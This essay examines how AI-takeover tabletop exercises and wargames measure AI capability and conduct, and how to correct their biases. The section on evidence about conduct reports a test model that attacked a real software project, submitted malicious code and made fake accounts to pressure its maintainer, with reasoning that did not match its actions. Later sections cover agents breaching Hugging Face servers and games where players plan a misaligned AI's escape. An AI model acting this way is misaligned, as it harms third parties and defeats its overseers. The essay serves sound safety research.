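Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add in their November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse where success depended on judgement. They scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did, and when the models designed new tests for AI, METR's staff found none of the tests useful. An exercise set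 in late 2026 would therefore overstate the AI's abilities if it made the AI as good at research judgement as at coding.

Time horizons are too imprecise to check an exercise round by round. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the rate of improvement holds up well under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every four months, that is nearly five months of progress. In an exercise with rounds as short as the AI Futures Project's, the error could cover two to five rounds.

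Multiplying an AI's time horizon by the same factor doesn't represent the same gain in ability each time, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A designer who multiplies the AI's horizon by ten every round may wrongly think the AI is improving steadily.

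Whether a scenario seems to understate or overstate AI can depend on the measure. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have been surprising, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. But Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on how AI performs in real work inside OpenAI and Google. He calculates that the scenario's figure for the length of task AI can complete 80 per cent of the time is more than a hundred times too high for both companies.

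Both could be right, because AI that can't finish a long project alone may still speed up research by doing thousands of short jobs for human scientists. Lifland's comparison suggests that the game's rules don't make AI research move too fast, while Naam's suggests that they shouldn't yet let the AI carry out a long plan without help. A designer who chooses a measure afterwards can probably find one that supports the exercise, so the written forecast should specify the measure.

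Outsiders also have to take some of the evidence on trust. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

### Evidence about conduct

Exercises also make assumptions about how an AI behaves, and a real incident offers some evidence about them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) describes a July 2026 test in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 was supposed to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. In the most severe case, the model targeted a real software project instead. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The institute says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

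Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 10 to 36 if the runs were independent. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

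The incident makes it easier for a facilitator to accept a plan in which the AI invents several people to pressure a stranger, because the AI player can point out that a real model has tried it. It is weaker evidence for the motives that exercises tend to give a misaligned AI, since Mythos 5 was pursuing its assigned task and nobody has shown that it sought power for itself.

The model's reasons were odd in a way few people playing an AI would think to imitate. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. A person playing a misaligned AI usually knows what the AI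 wants and lies about it, whereas developers may face a system whose stated reasons don't match what it does.

### Where measurement stops

Tests of today's systems can check whether an exercise gives its AI roughly the right skill, pace of improvement and conduct in the early rounds, but not how much power a superintelligence would have in the last rounds. No such system exists to test, and METR's scale depends on knowing how long a task takes a person. METR already has to estimate that time when no human tester has finished a task, and it couldn't do so for a task that no human could ever do, such as devising a plan beyond human understanding.

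Measured skill is also weak evidence of who would win. Two exercises could give the AI the same time horizon but differ in how well the humans monitor their networks or whether they have loyal AIs. Researchers can measure some of this by testing how often monitoring software catches a misbehaving model, but the results apply only to the models they tested. For rounds set after AI surpasses its testers, a critic can only compare the exercise with what its designers said they believed.

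## Which corrections have been proposed, and what does each cost?

People have suggested many ways to stop an exercise from making its AI too weak, including giving the AI's side more people or time, removing the prospect of winning, and having a language model play a role. Researchers have tested the language-model ideas most, though mainly in games about wars and diplomatic crises. Nobody seems to have measured how most of the other ideas would affect an AI exercise.

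### More people and more time for the AI

When a game designer published plans for a new version of The Endgame, a reader suggested letting an online audience play the AI. The audience could chat throughout the game, so it would discuss far more than the people in the room could. This would restore some of the AI's advantage in numbers and its division of labour. There is no known test of this suggestion. A less demanding alternative, also untested, is a small team of specialists who receive the scenario a week early.

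How much specialists or an audience of strangers would help depends on whether they think of better plans or just more of them. In the toy example, when people often noticed the AI's failures, better plans helped it much more than extra ones did. Strangers would mostly supply more plans, so specialists are probably the better choice if the exercise assumes that defenders often notice the AI's failures.

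Both options put more work on the facilitator. If an audience proposes 200 plans in a turn and the facilitator has time to rule on only ten, someone has to discard the other 190, which brings back the cap on actions. An audience that has come to be entertained may also vote for the funniest plan. The human players would spend more of the session hearing what the AI had done to them and less making decisions.

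### Putting the players on the AI's side

In The Treacherous Turn, a 2023 role-playing game, the players jointly act as a misaligned AI and the game master plays the humans who oppose it. The announcement, *The Treacherous Turn is finished*, presents the game as a way to red-team AI safety, which means looking for weaknesses by thinking like an attacker. It also encourages people to write scenarios around the kind of AI, company safety strategy and regulation they find most plausible.

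In The Treacherous Turn, each player typically controls one of the AI's specialisms and its upgrades, according to a page on the game's *Web Tool*. The AI spends points that represent computing power, and some actions take several turns. The players can therefore divide the work, and they have a whole session to discuss it. The sessions planned in *AI takeover tabletop RPG*, a call for playtesters, were three to four hours long, with a follow-up a week later.

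In the test scenario, a game-playing AI works in a nursing home. It can see a large world outside but cannot reach it, so it starts looking for the internet. The finished version gives the AI points for expressions of human happiness. According to The Treacherous Turn's *Downloads* (2023), players make progress easily in this scenario, outlandish plans earn rewards, and setbacks are "informative rather than punishing".

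This mostly reverses the bias. The players still need something to do and some chance of success, but meeting those needs now favors the AI. A game master who lets an outlandish plan work to keep the game lively makes the humans too gullible. One person also has to play every nurse, police officer and security team, so a shortage of players weakens the human side, as it usually does the AI side.

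The need to keep the game playable still weakens the AI in some ways. It begins in confinement and has to earn its upgrades, because players who could do everything in the first hour would have nothing to work towards. In the starter scenario, the AI has no digital specialism even though many obstacles are digital, which makes a good puzzle but is an odd weakness for software.

The Treacherous Turn could be more useful to organisers of ordinary exercises as a source of plans than as a source of results. Averaging its results with those of an ordinary exercise can't correct the exercise, since nobody knows the size of either error. However, the game's web tool lets players log their ideas and mark the ones they carried out. Somebody could collect these logs from many groups and check which plans the rules of an ordinary exercise would permit. One drawback of the game is that players don't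 practise the role of President.

### An AI that grows in secret

In the plans for the reworked Endgame, the AI grows stronger during play and keeps its abilities secret. Its initial weakness gives the humans an early chance, and the secrecy stops them from planning around the rules. If players know that the AI can't touch military networks until round five, they can safely ignore those networks until then, which no real government could do.

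The designer hoped to test the new version in 2026, but does not seem to have published any results. Even with the new version, the designer would still be tempted to set the pace of growth by what makes a good game. One remedy, also untested, would be to take the pace from a forecast, write it down before the first session, and show it to the players afterwards.

Secrecy could make players distrust the organisers. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, repeats a rule of thumb among wargamers that players accept a defeat if they understand why they lost, though he couldn't trace it to a published source. A player who loses to an ability nobody had mentioned may suspect the facilitator of inventing it on the spot. The organisers would need a longer discussion at the end, and a written schedule to prove that the ability wasn't improvised.

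### An exercise that nobody wins

The same designer considered having no victory conditions and seeing what happened. RAND's *Day After* exercises already work this way. Without a winner, designers have no win rate to adjust, but a facilitator may still hold the AI back so that the President has something to decide.

If a game doesn't score its players, they lose the satisfaction of a result, and some may try less hard. Researchers also lose information if nobody records whether the AI took control, but they can avoid this by defining a takeover beforehand and noting whether it happened. The AI player still needs goals, because an AI without them can't be misaligned.

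### Several openings

An exercise with a single starting state can show only what follows from that state. Organisers could instead start some sessions before a company builds the dangerous AI, some just afterwards and some when the developers first suspect the AI, which would reduce the influence of any one disputed assumption. Choosing the starting point would also make rare situations easier to study. If only five runs in 25 reach the point where developers have caught the AI but not yet acted, organisers could start all 25 there.

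Researchers already do this with language models. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), two imaginary countries compete for resources. The first nine rounds are fixed, and a language model makes one decision in round ten. In one version its country holds 10 per cent of the resources and its rival 55 per cent, and in another the shares are swapped. Because the history is fixed, the researchers can change the language of the prompt alone and compare the decisions.

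With human players, each new opening needs its own set of runs, so four openings could quadruple the cost of an exercise that already needs many sessions. Players also no longer cause the problems they face. Someone who spends three rounds refusing to fund safety research will probably learn more from the crisis than someone who reads in a briefing that their predecessor refused to fund it.

### Separate versions for teaching and for evidence

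The reworked Endgame was meant to teach the public, produce data and be fun, although its designer was partly inclined to choose just one aim. An organiser could keep all three aims by running two versions of a game. The teaching version could have a beatable AI, quick rulings and a satisfying end. The evidence version would follow what the designers believe would happen, even if the humans lost almost every time.

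No published AI exercise seems to have compared two such versions. Doing so would require a second design and a second set of players. There is also a risk that people will quote results from the wrong version, because officials are more likely to attend the enjoyable one, remember it and mention it in a speech. Organisers could reduce this risk by not recording who wins the enjoyable version.

### Publishing the rulings

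Stephen Downes-Martin, who chaired a working group on the validity of wargames, argues that an adjudicator is the dominant player rather than a neutral controller. He wants analysts to study adjudicators' behaviour as they study the players'. A British military handbook on wargaming asks organisers to record the reasons for rulings and to rotate adjudicators. In an AI exercise, this would mean publishing every run, including the dull ones, with the reason for each ruling. Readers could then see whether the adjudicator had rescued the humans.

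Epstein, who works with the Long Game Project, used a game the project built to test how much rulings can change an exercise. The game is about an incident in July 2026, when AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It has seven roles, including the lab, investigators and a regulator, and six turns, each covering a month.

The players' moves came from a fixed script. Each move had stated odds of success, the adjudicator set a target number, and a 20-sided die decided the result. Epstein kept the dice rolls the same and changed only the adjudicator, which was either a rulebook, a language model that could adjust the rulebook's target number, a language model that chose its own target number, or a panel of four language models.

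A language model ruled twice on the same 378 actions from nine games. Between rulings, it changed 3 to 6 per cent of the outcomes when it started from the rulebook and 14 to 16 per cent (53 to 60 actions) when it ruled freely. The panel changed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only eight, so 24 outcomes must have changed in one direction and 16 in the other. The success rate alone would not show this.

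One of the game's published findings rested on only 15 rulings, and its frequency changed in every re-run. If each ruling had an independent 15 per cent chance of changing, all 15 would stay the same in only about 9 per cent of re-runs.

Epstein recommends that organisers publish an adjudication statement, a paragraph on how they reached their rulings. The statement would report how often the adjudicator disagrees with itself and how many rulings support each conclusion. His figures come from language models, and nobody seems to have measured the facilitators of the main AI exercises in the same way. He also stresses that his test measures how much rulings vary, not whether they are right. For example, a rulebook that always kept the AI out of military networks would be perfectly consistent even if that outcome were unrealistic.

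A panel of people could reduce the influence of one facilitator's beliefs. The wargame designer Tom Mouat has everyone estimate the odds separately and reveal their answers at the same time. In groups of fewer than about twenty, he uses the median. He also records the spread of the estimates. In Epstein's test, though, the spread among the four language models did not predict which rulings were likely to change.

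These corrections take time, because somebody has to write down reasons while the players wait, and a panel is slower than one person. Officials may speak less freely if they expect their moves to be published. Some attack plans would also help real attackers, so organisers would have to remove details that a critic might need.

### Language models as adjudicators

A language model could adjudicate more plans than a facilitator has time for, which might let an exercise relax its cap on actions. The US Army War College (2025) tried model-assisted adjudication in a few seminars that played Pacific Strategy, a three-day game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The first day covers six months of crisis, the second two months in two turns, and the third 72 hours of fighting.

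Students on each side submitted plans, usually five to ten pages long. Their teachers uploaded both sides' plans, course material and the scenario book to a language model to find where the plans clashed and get a recommended outcome. The model then wrote a timeline of events and an intelligence report. The teachers decided the results of large battles themselves, and the model estimated the losses. In one case it put China's losses in a failed landing at about 70 per cent of two amphibious brigades.

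The teachers had to correct invented facts, and they also changed some outcomes to meet training goals, such as making students devote resources to recovering a disabled ship. Even with the model's help, the detailed report reached students 30 to 60 minutes after a first briefing. The college calls the results "universally positive", which is encouraging for a teaching game, but it doesn't describe any comparison with seminars in which people did all the adjudication.

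In this first trial, the teachers gave the model no criteria for recommending an outcome, so it chose its own. It weighed each plan's risk against its decisiveness and considered how well the plan combined different kinds of forces and used allies. These criteria were sensible and resembled the college's curriculum. But in an exercise about a misaligned AI, a model left to choose its own criteria might favour caution or boldness without the organisers noticing, and that preference could decide who wins.

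Language models can also yield to persuasive players. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, tested 22 models on a horror role-playing game. The models had to decide whether an action needed a dice roll or succeeded automatically. Each action came in a plain version and three persuasive ones, in which players boasted of their expertise, played down the danger or offered a bad argument, such as "Since the bricks have rough edges, I can climb up without difficulty".

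On average, the models waived about 9 per cent of the rolls the rules required. GPT-5.4 waived 8 per cent when the player spoke plainly and 43 per cent when the player offered a bad argument. Newer models were not reliably better, although two of the newest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, had overall error rates of only 7 per cent and 3 per cent.

An AI player who writes fluent plans could therefore win rulings that the plans don't deserve, which would make the AI too strong. A human team with a good lawyer could benefit in the same way. Chen and colleagues tested only whether the models called for a roll, so their results don't show how much a clever argument would change the odds.

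People may not challenge these mistakes. In *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025) warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without question. They also worry that players will try to "beat the machine" by learning what the software rewards instead of thinking about the enemy. At the US Naval War College, where the three work, experts debate their rulings and can explain them.

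A small game organised by the CIA and the technology investor In-Q-Tel suggests that people readily trust a model. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes the game, in which six people each worked with an AI assistant in April 2025. Everyone who answered the survey agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate". Only one player, who had much more experience of writing prompts than the others, asked an assistant to give its sources and show its reasoning.

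Compton and colleagues prefer to use models before play begins. Their college already prepares tables of likely results for common engagements, and simulations can help fill them in. Organizers of AI exercises could similarly ask security specialists to estimate the odds of common cyberattacks in advance. The facilitator would then rule faster on familiar plans and have more time for strange ones, though the tables would not help with plans that nobody had foreseen.

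### Language models as players

League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, observe that wargames give human players a strong bias towards action that they don't have in real life. Language models don't need to be kept interested, so they can play fifty games in which nothing goes wrong, or lose every time, without anyone having to change the rules. If they played every role, the main causes of playability bias would disappear. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* adds that today's wargames are expensive and opaque, and suggests that AI tools could open them to more people.

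*Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 studies of AI in wargames published between 2020 and 2025. It sorts games by whether players can invent their own moves and whether adjudicators can invent their own outcomes. Exercises about AI catastrophes mostly allow both. Language models have opened the most new possibilities in games of this kind, but the review also finds particular safety concerns there. Models can lose track of events in a long game, give reasons that don't match how they reached a decision, and tell operators what they want to hear. Developers also train models to be helpful and harmless, which may make them unconvincing adversaries.

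Instructing a model to play a character doesn't always work. In Brennan and colleagues' tests, one small model often leaned towards diplomacy even when its assigned character called for something else, though a larger model did so less. Lamparth and colleagues had a similar problem with characters described as pacifists or sociopaths.

#### An AI plays Russia

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes an exercise that George Mason University's National Security Institute held in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and other senior officers from 12 NATO countries played against ChatGPT, which ran Russia. In the scenario, Russia anchors a drilling platform with a naval escort in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. Each turn, the officers had 30 minutes to agree on a response by majority. If they couldn't, NATO did nothing that turn, though individual countries could still act.

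The organisers gave ChatGPT a list of Russian priorities, weights for different institutions and a penalty for escalation. It produced one national decision per turn. When Norway tried to board the platform, ChatGPT had Russia send armed coast guard ships, complain to the UN, ban some oil exports and stage media footage. This response split the officers between those who wanted to press on and those who feared losing the argument in public. Some also said that the AI's quick replies kept them under constant pressure.

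Officers and outside experts on Russia found much of this plausible, but they thought the AI was too rational. It never made a direct nuclear threat or acted out of wounded pride, and its agencies cooperated without corruption or delay. Wolfe attributes its caution partly to the escalation penalty and partly to the way models learn from written text. The AI also offered Poland export terms for a kind of gas it doesn't buy from Russia, and justified a safety zone by citing a maritime treaty that doesn't provide for one.

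Some of these faults might be strengths in an exercise about misaligned AI. A real AI could well be methodical, and its copies might coordinate better than Russian ministries do. But the organisers' penalty helped make this opponent restrained, so its restraint is weak evidence of what an AI would choose for itself. It also moved only once a turn. Having software play the AI doesn't make it any faster if the rules still make it wait for 15 officers to vote.

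#### How a small change in the scenario brought nuclear war

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, had AI players act out a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. In the first version, both sides set their own aims and avoided war, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides again avoided war. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear use.

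Kenneth Payne of King's College London found tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of his simulated games between leading models. League and Dawson suspect that the goals a game sets may explain such results better than any tendency of the models to escalate. But they played only a few runs of each version, and their game also differed from Payne's in letting the AI players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They can't tell which difference mattered, so they propose a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario, varying the goals and the move format separately.

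The wording of a prompt can matter even when the scenario stays the same. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions. Telling a model to "seize control" may produce a very different opponent from telling it to "protect your goals", so anyone who reports that the AI tried to take over should publish the prompt.

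Running a game more times won't reveal a bias that the model has in every run. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. In their Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model trained on many stories about rogue AI might similarly repeat a familiar plot. Using models from several companies would help expose this, unless they were all trained on the same stories.

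#### Whose behaviour does such a game reveal?

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that games between language models produce data about language models, while wargames exist to study human judgement. They would rather use models to write scenarios, help adjudicators and analyse notes. Their objection is strong when a model plays the President, because the question is usually what a human President would do. It is weaker when a model plays the AI, since that role isn't human, but the model is still much less capable than a superintelligence and may have quite different aims.

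A game without human players can also keep limits that only humans needed. In *AGI multi-agent alignment simulation*, language models play four AI companies racing to build artificial general intelligence, and panels of models judge the game. A computer could handle thousands of moves, but each company can make at most two per turn, from a list of seven. The companies are always truthful about their actions, and no move lets an AI deceive its developer or copy itself. In dozens of three-turn runs, the scoring weights heavily influenced the companies' choices. Companies bought computing power when the scoring formula favored resources and showed more restraint when it favored the judges' rating of their alignment.

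In Defense One's *Should I use AI in my wargame?*, Stephen Worman and Bryan Rooney, who study wargaming at RAND, consider AI fairly safe to use when the topic is familiar, because people can check its answers against other research. They see the greatest danger when a new kind of game explores a poorly understood question. An AI-run game about superintelligence would usually fit that description.

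The most promising use of language models may be to give the person playing the AI a large staff of them. A hundred copies could draft plans in the half-hour that one person has now, which would restore some of the AI's numbers and speed. Three-quarters of those who answered the Snow Globe survey said their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. But today's models can't plan as a superintelligence would, and the facilitator would have even more plans to judge. Nobody seems to have measured the effect in a published AI exercise.

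### One exercise, redesigned

The session that Adler joined was meant to explore endings beyond the two in the *AI 2027* forecast. Suppose its organisers instead wanted to estimate how often people in these roles would stop a misaligned AI from taking control. They would keep the characters and the secret dice roll that sets the AI's values, and report the misaligned runs separately. They could then make six changes.

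| Change | Distortion it addresses | What the players lose |
|---|---|---|
| The designers write down their forecast and the pace of the AI's growth before the first session | Adjusting the AI to suit the players | A facilitator who can ease off when the game looks hopeless |
| Four specialists play the AI, with a week to prepare and language models to draft plans | One person's limited planning | An opponent who starts out as unprepared as they are |
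| The AI's side can submit twenty plans a round | The cap on actions | Time, since somebody has to rule on each plan |
| Three facilitators estimate each plan's odds separately and use the median | One facilitator's beliefs | Quick answers |
| Half the sessions open when the developers first suspect the AI | Too few runs that reach that moment | The chance to shape what led up to it |
| Play covers 18 months, even if superintelligence arrives earlier | Endings that come too soon | A guaranteed part in the last round |

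With the extra plans, rulings would take up most of the day. Suppose the humans submit ten plans a round, the extra plans bring the total to 30, and each ruling takes three minutes. Every half-hour of decisions would be followed by 90 minutes of rulings. Six rounds, each covering three months, would last 12 hours, and the human players would spend only three of those hours making decisions.

If the organisers worked out odds beforehand for the 20 most predictable plans, and ruling on each of those took a minute, the rulings would take 50 minutes a round in total. The session would then last eight hours, and the human players would still spend five of those hours waiting.

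The original takes about 52 hours of people's time, with a dozen players and a facilitator for four hours. The new version takes 144 hours, with 11 players in human roles, four in AI roles and three facilitators for eight hours. If each player in an AI role also prepares for ten hours, the total is 184, about three and a half times the original. A comparison of two rules might need nearly 200 sessions, which would bring the difference to more than 24,000 hours.

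The players would also lose more often, and sooner. If the designers believe a misaligned AI has a one-in-five chance of taking control in each round, it would win within three rounds in 49 per cent of the misaligned runs and within six in 74 per cent. In about half of the misaligned runs, the person playing the President would make decisions for at most 90 minutes before the game ended.

The organisers could use the remaining hours for a second game from an earlier starting state, with a weaker AI and quicker rulings. This would give the players the practice they came for, but the organisers would have to exclude the second game from the results, even if the players found it more memorable.
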